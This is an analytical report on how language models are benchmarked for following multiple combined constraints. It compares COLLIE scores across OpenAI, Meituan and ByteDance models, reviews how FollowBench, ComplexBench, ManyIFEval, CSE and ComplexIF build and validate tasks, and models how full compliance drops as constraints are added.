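OpenAI has published COLLIE scores for two generations of its models. The figures below come from its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025). The last column shows scores on an internal OpenAI test of difficult instructions, based on feedback from developers who use its models. OpenAI ran its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, at their high-effort setting.

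| Model | Reasoning model | COLLIE | Hard developer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 99.0% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini | yes | 98.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 98.5% | 65.8% |
| o3 | yes | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 96.9% | 56.1% |
| o4-mini | yes | 96.1% | 44.7% |
| o1 | yes | 95.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 65.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 54.6% | 45.1% |
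| GPT-4o mini | no | 52.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | no | 50.2% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | no | 42.5% | 31.6% |

Every reasoning model in the table scores at least 95.3%, and no other model scores above 72.3%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 had in July 2023. GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest model in its family, beat GPT-4.5 by almost 25 points.

COLLIE's tasks suit reasoning unusually well, because a model that can write a draft, number its words and revise it before answering doesn't have to get everything right in one pass from left to right. This is similar to the feedback experiment, except that the model finds its own mistakes. GPT-4 reached 66% with corrections from a program, while o1 reached 95.3% without any, although o1 was also a newer model in other ways. Reasoning made much less difference on IFEval, where few constraints depend on exact counts or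 positions. There, o3-mini led GPT-4.1 by 6.5 points, compared with 32.9 points on COLLIE.

COLLIE barely distinguishes between the highest-scoring models. If OpenAI ran each of the 2,080 tasks once, GPT-5 failed about 21 and o3-mini about 27. A difference of six tasks could easily be due to chance, and some of the failures may come from the checker or from odd tasks.

### Other companies' scores and Collie-Hard

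Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, gives GPT-4.1 a score of 50.0% on its model page *LongCat Flash Chat*, almost 16 points below OpenAI's figure for the same model. That difference is as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's own table. It could come from choices such as running only part of the dataset, averaging over structures instead of tasks, or removing an opening like "Here is your paragraph" before the check. Meituan's scores still fit the general pattern. In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company describes its model as "non-thinking" and compares it with others of that kind. Meituan's model scored 57.1% on COLLIE, ahead of Kimi-K2 at 56.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet at 51.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 43.8%.

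More recent models appear in ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the AI research team of the company behind TikTok. The team's earlier card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), has results for a test that it calls "Collie-Hard":

| Model | COLLIE, Seed2.0 card | "Collie-Hard", Seed1.8 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | | 99.0 (OpenAI's figure) |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.9 | |
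| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 94.0 | |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 93.9 | |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 91.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.8 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Seed1.8 | | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 69.5 |

Despite its name, Collie-Hard may not be harder than COLLIE. ByteDance Seed doesn't explain the difference where the card introduces its language benchmarks, and cites only the original COLLIE paper there. The two models that appear in both columns scored slightly higher on Collie-Hard. GPT-5's score is also identical to the one OpenAI published for ordinary COLLIE, and ByteDance Seed marks it as taken from the developer's own report. Either the two names refer to the same test, or that row of the card compares GPT-5's score on one test with other models' scores on another. Until someone documents the difference, there is no good reason to treat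 Collie-Hard as a separate, harder benchmark.

If the two tests are the same, reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score. ByteDance Seed ran Seed1.8 at its highest reasoning setting, and it scored 72.6%, about the same as GPT-4.5 without reasoning. The Claude models may be another example. The price list in the Seed2.0 card includes their "thinking" versions, but the results table doesn't specify which setting produced the scores. All the models in the table date from 2025 or early 2026. The developers of the models that scored below 90% have since released newer ones, so these lower scores don't establish a current limit.

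### What a near-perfect score leaves unmeasured

GPT-5 failed 1% of COLLIE's tasks and 36% of OpenAI's hard developer instructions. The two tests also rank models differently, though they should produce roughly the same order if the second were simply harder. They agree loosely on the models that don't reason, with GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini taking the first three places on both. But GPT-4.1 trails o3 by more than 32 points on COLLIE and is slightly ahead of it on developer instructions. GPT-4.5 trails o3-mini by 26 points on COLLIE and beats it by four on developer instructions. A COLLIE score close to 100% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model follows hard developer instructions.

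OpenAI lists six categories of instruction in its internal test, and most have no equivalent in COLLIE. Some instructions forbid a behaviour, such as telling the user to contact support. Others set an order, such as asking for a name before an email address, or tell the model to admit when it doesn't have the requested information. Others require a format such as XML, or a ranking of items by a property such as population. The closest match to COLLIE is the category that requires certain content, but OpenAI's example is the amount of protein in a nutrition plan, which the model has to work out, while a COLLIE constraint would only require the word "protein". Because the test is private, outsiders can't tell how much each category contributes to the failures, or how many of the failures are grading errors.

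ByteDance Seed provides a similar comparison. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 points on COLLIE, but on the three other instruction-following tests in the same table the two are practically level:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | 96.9 | 79.8 |
| MultiChallenge (using details from earlier in a conversation) | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| MARS-Bench (long dialogues about sport) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
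| Inverse IFEval (instructions that go against habits from training) | 72.3 | 72.4 |

The team's own models show the same thing over time. Between Seed1.8 and Seed2.0 Pro, the COLLIE score rose by 21 points, if Collie-Hard is COLLIE. On the team's in-house benchmark of 912 complex instructions, mostly modelled on Chinese-language products, the score rose by only 2.4 points, from 72.9% to 75.3%. Seed2.0 Pro scored 46.0% in that benchmark's format category. The example given for the category is a system that rewrites explanations for young children and must end every sentence with a cheerful emoji. This closely resembles COLLIE's requirement that sentences end in given words, but the model also has to explain something properly to a child and follow the rule throughout the text. One example can't establish why the category score is so low, but it illustrates how a constraint that COLLIE can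 express may become harder within a larger task.

COLLIE's prompts give the text no purpose beyond meeting the constraints. A request for two sentences ending in "math" and "rock" leaves the subject open, so the model can choose whatever content makes those endings easy. When a person asks for a refund policy to be explained in two sentences, the policy determines most of the content, and the model has to meet the constraints while conveying it. COLLIE's scores don't measure how well a model handles conflicts between required content and required form.

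High COLLIE scores also don't measure the quality of the text. In 2023, GPT-4 often answered word03 tasks with made-up words, and it was GPT-4 itself that rated its passages close to human-written ones for coherence. The recent announcements give only the pass rate, so we can't tell from them whether models that score 99% still invent words to satisfy the checker.

The 99% applies to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. OpenAI also offers a "minimal" setting, which answers faster and without extensive reasoning, but its published table has no COLLIE score for that setting. Models without reasoning score much lower, so a developer who chooses the minimal setting may not get the same result.

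## How do other benchmarks combine constraints?

COLLIE-v1 has 13 fixed constraint structures, joins their constraints only with "and", and gives the model no topic to write about. Other benchmarks differ on each of these points. Some keep one request and vary the number of constraints on it, some use conditions and sequences, and one spreads the constraints over a conversation. They also differ in how they ensure that a task has at least one correct answer, which affects the combinations they include.

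### Adding constraints to the same request

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start with a simple request and add one constraint at a time until there are five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on. Neighbouring versions differ by a single addition, so a researcher can see where a model starts to fail. The benchmark has 820 requests, which makes 164 series of five. (FollowBench uses "level" for the number of constraints, not for a unit of text.)

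The benchmark also defines constraints much more broadly than COLLIE does. Its categories include content, style, format and "situation", which means background that the answer should take into account rather than a rule about the text. In one series, a user asks how to be more productive when working from home, then adds that they have worked remotely since the pandemic began, and then that they have a small child.

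In another category, the prompt contains five worked examples, and the model has to answer a new question in the right format. At first all five examples use the same format. Later versions mix in more formats, up to five, and the model has to find the examples whose question is worded like the new one and copy their answer format. The answer still has to match only one format, so these versions add distractions but no new requirements. This category makes up 200 of the 820 requests, so an overall average for "five constraints" mixes tasks that have five requirements with tasks that have one requirement and many distractions.

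In most series, all the constraints belong to one category. Only 85 requests, 17 for each number of constraints, mix categories, for instance by asking the model to swap the first and last words of a sentence and begin its response with "###".

Each series adds its constraints in a fixed order, so if a model passes the fourth version and fails the fifth, the cause could be the number of constraints or the last one added. Averaging over many series removes this ambiguity only if the later constraints are no harder in themselves than the earlier ones. That isn't guaranteed, because GPT-4 wrote many of the additions by rewriting the previous request, and Jiang and colleagues then picked the most relevant and challenging results.

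Harada and colleagues also keep the request fixed in their benchmark, ManyIFEval, but an algorithm chooses the constraints from a common list. They took 216 task descriptions from IFEval, such as "Write a blog post about a trip to Japan", and made ten versions of each, with one to ten constraints. A version with four might require the word "temple", three bullet points, no commas and no capital letters, all of which a program can check. The same type of constraint can appear in a short list or a long one, so its effect is easier to separate from the effect of the number of constraints.

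The common list has only 15 types, so the 216 prompts with ten constraints have quite similar constraints, even though their topics differ. If no type appears twice in a prompt, any two of these prompts share at least five types, and would share nearly seven on average if the types were chosen at random.

ManyIFEval checks whether a response follows the constraints, but not whether it does the task, such as writing a blog post about Japan. StyleMBPP, a companion benchmark for code by Harada and colleagues, checks both. It gives each of 500 short Python problems one to six style rules, such as adding a licence notice or indenting with spaces instead of tabs. The problems already come with tests that show whether the code works, and programs can check the style rules too.

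### Drawing combinations at random

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* introduces Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), which has 36 constraint types and combines up to twelve in one task. The types range from avoiding a given word to including a sentence that correctly states the text's word count. To make a task, a program draws a random set of types, chooses values for them, shuffles their order and checks the set for contradictions. If it finds one, it draws again. Otherwise, it adds a topic and writes the prompt.

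The paper's example task is to write a short essay about renewable energy under four constraints: avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight characters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". This is harder than the real tasks should be, because the program is supposed to ban only letters that rank between fifth and fifteenth in frequency, and "e" ranks first. The ranges for the constraints' values are the same whether a task has one constraint or twelve. A required word count, for example, is always between 40 and 60, so the targets don't get stricter as constraints are added.

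The selection process described in the paper favoured constraint types that combine easily. One candidate required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. That would fix the length and order of the sentences and limit their number, so it would clash with many other types. The final version only requires a run of sentences in which each has more words than the previous two combined. Favouring compatible types is sensible for a benchmark that needs sets of twelve, but CSE probably contains less conflict between constraints than an unselected list would.

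CSE also has a separate group of impossible tasks, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". They are meant to show which of the conflicting constraints a model breaks.

### Conditions and sequences

In all of these benchmarks, the constraints in a task apply together. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, argue that this leaves out much of the structure of real requests. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and covers the following forms:

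| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| And | Summarise a news story in bullet points, within 100 words. |
| Chain | Introduce the "Mona Lisa" by giving its year, then its background, then its impact. |
| Selection | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese. |
| Nested | Analyse the sentiment of a customer's comment. If it is negative, find the reason, and respond differently depending on whether the reason is the product itself. |

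A Selection task tests whether the model can work out which constraints apply. The request has $m$ branches with expected outputs $Y_1, \ldots, Y_m$, and a selection function $S$ gives the number of the correct branch under a condition, so the expected output is $Y_{S(\text{condition})}$. For example, if the painting is the "Mona Lisa", the condition is false, so the description should be in Chinese and even a perfect English description would fail.

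This makes it harder to say how many constraints a task has. A request with two branches of three constraints contains six constraints, but only three apply to the answer. In a Chain, a later step may depend on the result of an earlier one, so one mistake can make the rest impossible to do properly. Constraint counts in ComplexBench are therefore not comparable to those in CSE.

Wen and colleagues sort the constraints into four types, which they divide into 19 dimensions. Lexical constraints concern particular words, and format constraints cover length, layout and punctuation. Semantic constraints cover topic, style, personality and sentiment. Utility constraints include factual correctness and completion of the basic task. COLLIE and ManyIFEval do not require the model to complete the basic task, so it can pass without writing anything useful.

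People wrote the tasks by editing existing requests, some from real applications and some from earlier benchmarks including IFEval and FollowBench. Each writer had a quota of constraint types and forms to include. In Selection tasks, the writers put the correct branch in some positions more often than others, so a model that tended to choose one position could have scored well by luck. Wen and colleagues corrected this by creating versions with different conditions, so that each branch is correct in some version. For instance, reversing the condition about the animal would make English the right language for the "Mona Lisa".

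The ComplexBench paper also examines 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday requests mostly had simple forms that earlier benchmarks covered, while the professional ones included conditions and nested structures. ComplexBench's extra forms are therefore more relevant to professional use than to everyday chat.

### Selecting parts of the text

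Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, take an approach closer to COLLIE's. They too write constraints in a formal grammar, which a program can both turn into English and check. Each constraint has three parts: a procedure for finding some part of the answer, a relation, and a value. For example, a rule that the last sentence of the second paragraph must begin with "soft" would have these parts:

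| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Procedure | take the second paragraph, then its last sentence |
| Relation | starts with |
| Value | "soft" |

The procedure works from larger units to smaller ones, like COLLIE's nested positions, but it has more ways to select text. It can select all units of a kind, everything before or after a given unit, or the text between units. A single rule can therefore cover the opening of every sentence, which COLLIE's published grammar does not allow. If any sentence breaks the rule, the whole rule counts as failed. The grammar also includes lines, bullet points, punctuation marks and custom text patterns. Despite the benchmark's name, many of its rules are structural in this report's sense, such as an exact number of sentences.

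LexInstructEval has 1,243 English and 1,232 Chinese instructions, which Ren and colleagues built separately instead of translating one set into the other. A formula sorts the instructions into easy, medium and hard. It gives more points to deeper procedures, unusual selections and strict relations, then multiplies the total by a factor that grows with the number of constraints. A "hard" instruction may have many simple constraints or fewer complicated ones, so comparing the three groups can't isolate the effect of the number of constraints.

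### Spreading constraints over a conversation

In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu and colleagues place constraints at different points in a conversation. Only the final answer is scored, and it must satisfy everything the user has asked for so far. The program-checked part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints and four to ten user messages. The first constraint is always in the opening message, and any others come later.

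In one task, a user asks for a poem about nature and love that includes "land", "river" and "forest" in quotation marks, each followed by an unquoted explanation. In the second message, the user asks for something more lyrical. In the third, the user adds that each sentence must start with the last word of the previous sentence. In the fourth, the user asks for a more timeless and elegant version without repeating either rule, but the final poem has to follow both.

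The tested model writes only that last poem. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies when Xu and colleagues built the benchmark, so every tested model continues the same conversation. This makes the comparison fair, but it may also make the task easier than a real conversation, where the model would have to build on its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. All the earlier poems in this example follow the rules in force at that point, so the tested model has correct examples to copy.

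Another language model plays the user. It plans messages that ask only for content, so that they won't contradict the constraints, and then rewrites them to include the constraints. A program discards the task if this rewriting changes a number or a quoted phrase. Even so, the second message in the poem task asks for "around 12 lines" as well as content. The program doesn't check this format requirement, so a model could pass with a four-line poem, although it's debatable whether the limit still applies after two more revisions.

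The other part of the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with one to 20 yes-or-no criteria each, which Xu and colleagues call rubric items. In one task, the standing instructions define a social media strategist called Pixel, whose knowledge of trends stops in early 2023. The user later asks for the hashtags that are popular in June 2024. An LLM judge decides whether Pixel admits not knowing, which is one of the criteria. Another is whether the response contains an emoji, which a program can check. Xu and colleagues removed 462 criteria that referred to earlier replies or to the whole conversation, because they couldn't be judged from the final answer alone.

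### Making sure that an answer exists

It is easy to create an unsolvable task by accident, and every model will fail it. Suppose a request asks for a total of 50 words, six sentences, and at least ten words in each sentence. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but six sentences of at least ten words each need at least 60 words, which exceeds the total.

COLLIE avoids this by taking its targets from an existing text. Jiang and colleagues do the same for FollowBench's story tasks, taking the number of sentences, the keywords and the style from an existing story. This works for any number of constraints, but the benchmark can only include combinations that occur in the source texts. For example, it is possible to write a 50-word paragraph in which no word appears twice, but a random sample of books and news articles would contain few such paragraphs.

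People check most of FollowBench and all of ComplexBench. In FollowBench, two annotators check whether each added constraint is valid, and a third settles disagreements. ComplexBench's reviewers send a task back until it is clear and realistic and has at least one reasonable answer. Human review is probably the only workable method for tone or complicated conditions, where there is nothing to calculate, but it is less dependable for arithmetic. A reviewer could easily miss that one constraint requires the word "algorithm", which has nine letters, while another limits words to eight letters.

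Review also favours certain tasks, because reviewers remove requests that look odd to them, even if those requests have an answer. ComplexBench's reviewers also had to make sure that each task was difficult for most models and could separate good models from bad ones. Its mix of constraints therefore partly reflects what models found hard in 2024 and is not a neutral sample of what users ask for.

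LexInstructEval combines a program with human review, but the program's "conflict filter" mainly checks the form of individual rules. It prevents rules that require a sentence to be greater than five, for example, because only a count can be compared with a number. It also removes roundabout rules, such as one about how the text before the fifth sentence begins, which is the same as a rule about how the first sentence begins. Neither check would detect a conflict between a rule that requires three paragraphs and another that requires four. A language model looks for obvious contradictions of this kind, and expert annotators review what remains.

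### Conflict maps and arithmetic

Harada and colleagues first removed ten of IFEval's 25 constraint types. Some were hard to combine with anything, such as repeating the prompt or giving two different responses, and others had very low success rates on their own. They then listed the types that can conflict, such as all capitals with all lower case, or a character limit with a required number of paragraphs, and their algorithm selects only compatible types. The resulting prompts are less likely to be impossible, but they are easier than prompts built from a random selection of IFEval's types would be.

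A list of conflicting pairs can't rule out every impossible task, as the 50-word example shows. Blocking a pair can also exclude many reasonable tasks. For example, a character limit and a required number of paragraphs conflict only if the limit is very low.

CSE deals with both problems by checking the actual values. Its program blocks some pairs in all cases, such as sentences that keep getting longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. For other types it does the arithmetic. It multiplies the number of sentences by the minimum length and compares the result with the word limit, and it looks for banned letters in required words. The share of combinations that it rejects rises quickly:

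| Constraints in the task | Possible combinations of types | Rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58,905 | about 32% | about 40,000 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | about 61% | about 751,000 |
| 8 | 30 million | about 82% | about 5.3 million |
| 10 | 254 million | about 94% | about 16 million |
| 12 | 1.25 billion | about 98% | about 24 million |

Many combinations of twelve constraints remain, but they aren't a typical selection, because types that conflict with many others seldom appear in long lists. Several of these types control the number of sentences. One requires the last words of the sentences to begin with letters that spell a hidden word, which always has five letters, so the text must have five sentences. Another asks for a number of paragraphs with at least two sentences in each. The two can't appear together if the second asks for three or more paragraphs, since those need at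 least six sentences. A ban on digits excludes the types that require particular numbers or a numbered list. Types with few conflicts, such as avoiding a single word, are much more likely to appear in long lists.

The paper tests whether this makes the long lists harder, and finds no significant difference in the average difficulty of the individual constraint types across constraint counts. This eases concern about one possible bias, but the test measures each type's difficulty on its own, so it can't show that the surviving combinations are typical in how their constraints affect one another.

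Some of the surviving constraints are also redundant. CSE allows a task to require both an exact word count and a word count divisible by some number, but only if the exact count is divisible by that number, so any answer that meets the first constraint also meets the second. Similarly, a text in which every word is different can't repeat a two-word sequence or end two sentences with the same word, but CSE counts each of those as a separate constraint. A task with twelve constraints may therefore contain fewer than twelve separate requirements.

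More seriously, the paper's list of checks seems to miss some contradictions. One type requires each sentence to be longer (or shorter) than the one before, and another requires the sentence lengths to read the same forwards and backwards. No text of two or more sentences can do both. The list also doesn't block pairing a ban on all digits with a requirement to state the word count as a numeral. The list mentions a type that is no longer among the final 36, so it may describe an older version of the program, and the current version may catch these cases.

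If it doesn't, the errors would be concentrated in the longest lists. The probability that two particular types both appear in a random set of $k$ out of 36 is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{36 \times 35},$$

which is about 1% for four constraints and 10.5% for twelve. Each missed pair would therefore make roughly a tenth of the random twelve-constraint sets impossible, before the other checks remove any. A fall in scores at high counts could then partly come from impossible tasks. Finding a correct answer to each task, by hand or by program, would settle the matter.

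### Keeping only what a strong model can solve

Xu and colleagues check that each task has a correct answer. After building a conversation, they have a strong model write up to eight final responses and keep the task only if at least one satisfies every constraint. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for the program-checked tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for the rest. This catches conflicts that nobody thought to list, including those between a constraint and the topic. It also works for criteria such as tone, though the result then depends on the judge's accuracy.

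They still had to exclude some constraint types by hand. One accepts only a fixed list of 27 European capitals, so the response can't also answer the user's question. Six others, such as answering with one of four options and no explanation, can only be used alone.

The main drawback is that the filter removes difficult tasks along with impossible ones. If the strong model has a probability $p$ of satisfying all the constraints on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a task survives with probability

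$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

A task that the model solves half the time has a 99.6% chance of being kept, but one that it solves 2% of the time has only a 15% chance, even though it is also solvable.

This affects tasks with several constraints the most. If the model satisfies any single constraint half the time and its failures are independent, it satisfies three together 12.5% of the time. Only 66% of the three-constraint tasks are then kept, compared with 99.6% of the single-constraint ones. The three-constraint tasks that are kept will also tend to have easier combinations. Comparing tasks with one and three constraints therefore probably understates how much difficulty the additional constraints add.

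The published numbers fit this pattern. After the filter and some further exclusions, about 65% of the tasks had a single constraint. Xu and colleagues then selected a more balanced set, which reduced the share to 46%. This selection couldn't restore the combinations that the filter had removed because the strong model failed them eight times.

The choice of filtering model matters too. The tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 kept were easier for almost every tested model than those that GPT-5.4 kept. The benchmark also tests Claude Opus 4.6 itself, which might have an advantage in the rubric part over models that had no part in the selection, because it had already produced a passing answer to every task there.

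Even a stored answer doesn't permanently guarantee that a task is solvable. When Xu and colleagues updated their checking programs, the saved answers to three tasks no longer passed. Those tasks may still have other correct answers, but the saved ones no longer prove that the tasks can be solved.

The table below compares the designs. For ComplexBench, the maximum number of constraints comes from Harada and colleagues.

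| Benchmark | Levels covered | Constraints per task | Composition | How designers ensure an answer exists | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE-v1 | character to passage | mostly 1–4, sometimes more | all at once | targets from existing texts | program |
| FollowBench | word to whole answer, plus content and background | 1–5 | mostly all at once, added one by one | human review, with existing texts for stories | program or LLM judge |
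| ComplexBench | word to whole answer, plus meaning and usefulness | up to 14 | all at once, in sequence, by condition, nested | human review | LLM judge supported by programs |
| LexInstructEval | character to whole answer | 1 or more | all at once | rules on form, then a language model and human review | program |
| ManyIFEval | character to whole answer | 1–10 | all at once | list of conflicting types | program |
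| CSE | character to whole answer | 1–12 | all at once | blocked pairs and arithmetic | program |
| ComplexIF, program-checked | character to whole answer | 1–3 | all at once, stated over several messages | a strong model solves it within eight tries | program |
| ComplexIF, rubric | mainly whole answer | 1–20 | all at once, often stated over several messages | a strong model solves it within eight tries | mostly LLM judge, some programs |

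## How fast does full compliance fall as constraints are added?

Suppose an answer has to meet $k$ constraints, and a model meets each one with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. The probability that it meets all of them is then

$$P_k = p^k.$$

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, this product rule gives a full pass rate of 81% with two constraints, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The rule assumes that failures are independent and that all the constraints are equally hard. Using it to predict the full pass rate for longer lists also assumes that $p$ stays the same at every length. Benchmarks that vary the number of constraints show where each assumption holds.

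### The product rule on ManyIFEval

GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) met 85% of the individual constraints in ManyIFEval's ten-constraint prompts. The product rule predicts a full pass rate of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, and Harada and colleagues measured 21%. It works nearly as well for other models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | One constraint alone | Per-constraint rate at ten | Predicted full pass rate at ten | Measured |
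|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Small differences in how often models meet each constraint become large differences in how often they meet all ten. With one constraint, these six models are within six percentage points of each other, but their full pass rates at ten constraints range from 2% to 78%. To pass 90% of the ten-constraint prompts, a model would have to meet about 99% of the constraints.

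Most of the measured rates are slightly below the prediction. Rounding explains some of this, since the prediction for o3-mini would be 78% if its true rate were 97.5%. The constraints also aren't equally hard, and for a given average, unequal rates always have a lower product than equal ones. If a model always meets one constraint and meets another 60% of the time, its average is 80%, so the prediction for the pair is 64%, but it can pass both only 60% of the time.

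StyleMBPP, the companion benchmark for code, has an extreme case of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of the style rules when it had to follow all six, which predicts a full pass rate of 26%, but the actual rate was 1%. The model kept its lines under the length limit 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time alongside the other five. Since every six-rule prompt includes the line limit, the full pass rate couldn't exceed 2%. When Harada and colleagues multiplied the separate rates for each rule, measured in six-rule prompts, their predictions were off by only about one percentage point on average.

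They also tested how well results from short lists predict results for longer ones. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, using only the number of constraints. Its prediction for ten constraints was off by 3 points on average when they fitted the regression to lists of up to nine, and by 15 points when they fitted it to lists of up to five. A developer who needs a model to follow ten rules should therefore test it on lists close to that length.

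### What CSE found at one to twelve constraints

ManyIFEval's constraints are mostly easy on their own. CSE, from August 2026, uses harder ones, and its 15 models passed only 70.7% of the tasks that had a single constraint. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* fits the average per-constraint rate with the formula

$$p(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added constraint leaves the rate at 92.2% of its previous value. The paper fitted the formula to tasks with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by only 0.2 points on average. At eight constraints, models still met 40.7% of them, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. The full pass rate fell by about 30% with each constraint, and by twelve it was 1.4%.

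The averages hide very different declines:

| Model | Per-constraint rate at 1 | At 4 | At 8 | At 12 | Full pass rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
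| Average of all 15 | 70.7% | 55.7% | 40.8% | 29.2% | |

GPT-5.5 passed more than half of the tasks with up to six constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer, and Kimi K2.6 was below half even with one. Only the two best models reached the five or six constraints that the paper's abstract gives as the limit of reliable instruction following, and passing half the time is a generous standard of reliability. GPT-5.5 met only 85.8% of the individual constraints at six, so its full compliance there must be below 90%, although the paper seems to suggest that it can handle about six constraints if a developer wants 90% compliance.

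The formula fits the average much better than it fits individual models. The paper's fitted rate for GPT-5.5 is a loss of 2.7% per constraint. At that rate, its score would have fallen from 98.4% to about 73% at twelve constraints, but it fell to 53.0%, with most of the loss after eight. Llama 3.1 405B's score levelled off instead, because the model could still satisfy the easy constraints in a long list. The average curve is smooth partly because it combines models whose decline speeds up with models whose decline slows down.

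Some of the fall in the table also reflects the test settings rather than how many constraints a model can handle. Most models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which reasoning can use up before the answer is finished. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro first fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second in the main results with a limit of 16,384 tokens, but would have ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096.

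### Which types of constraint suffer most

Each added constraint lowers the relative pass rate of structural constraints about twice as much as that of lexical ones. To compare easy types with hard ones, the CSE paper divides each type's pass rate at $k$ constraints by its pass rate when it is the only constraint. This relative rate falls by about 7.3 percentage points per added constraint for structural types and 3.6 for lexical types. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the ratio between the two declines is 1.9 to 2.3. Among CSE's eight groups, the rate falls fastest for structural constraints, followed by rules about the order or relative length of sentences, and most slowly for lexical constraints.

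Several constraints that models almost always meet alone end up with very different averages:

| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Average over all tasks, 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, with a minimum number of sentences in each | 100% | 40% |
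| Begin each sentence with the last word of the previous one | 86% | 30% |

A result from single-constraint tests would give no hint that an exact paragraph count is so much more fragile than a banned word.

The lexical and structural categories overlap, though. CSE classes an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, as lexical. But an acrostic also fixes the number of sentences, and compliance with it falls about as fast as compliance with the structural types. The slow average decline for the lexical group comes mainly from constraints such as including or avoiding particular words.

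Compliance with a hard constraint can decline slowly as others are added. Models avoided a given letter 47% of the time when that was the only constraint and 45% of the time in lists of eight or more. They made the total word count divisible by a given number in 24% of single-constraint tasks and in 18% of tasks with eight or more constraints. Any text's word count has some chance of being divisible by five, so a model that isn't counting will sometimes pass. If much of the success rate comes from chance, adding constraints can't lower it much.

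### Why averages over models mislead

The product rule greatly underestimates the full pass rate when applied to CSE's averages. At eight constraints, the per-constraint rate was 40.7%, so the rule predicts a full pass rate of $0.407^8$, or less than 0.1%. The measured rate was 5.7%, more than 70 times as high.

One reason is that the average combines strong and weak models. Suppose half the models meet each constraint 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Their average is 40%, and $0.4^8$ is only 0.07%. But the strong half passes all eight constraints 5.8% of the time and the weak half practically never, so the true average is 2.9%. In general, for $n$ models with rates $p_1, \ldots, p_n$,

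$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{k},$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the models have the same rate or $k$ is 1. The product rule has to be applied to each model before averaging.

Doing this for CSE's 15 models raises the prediction from less than 0.1% to 1.5%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of the 1.5%. The mix of models is therefore a large part of the explanation, but a gap remains between 1.5% and 5.7%.

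The rest must come from constraints passing or failing together in the same answer. The CSE paper measured this for 601 pairs of constraint types and found an average correlation of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always pass or fail together. The paper concludes that failures are nearly independent, which is fair for a single pair, but eight constraints form 28 pairs, and their weak correlations add up. We can represent these correlations by letting each model's pass rate vary from task to task, usually with a beta-binomial distribution. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the predicted average would rise from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

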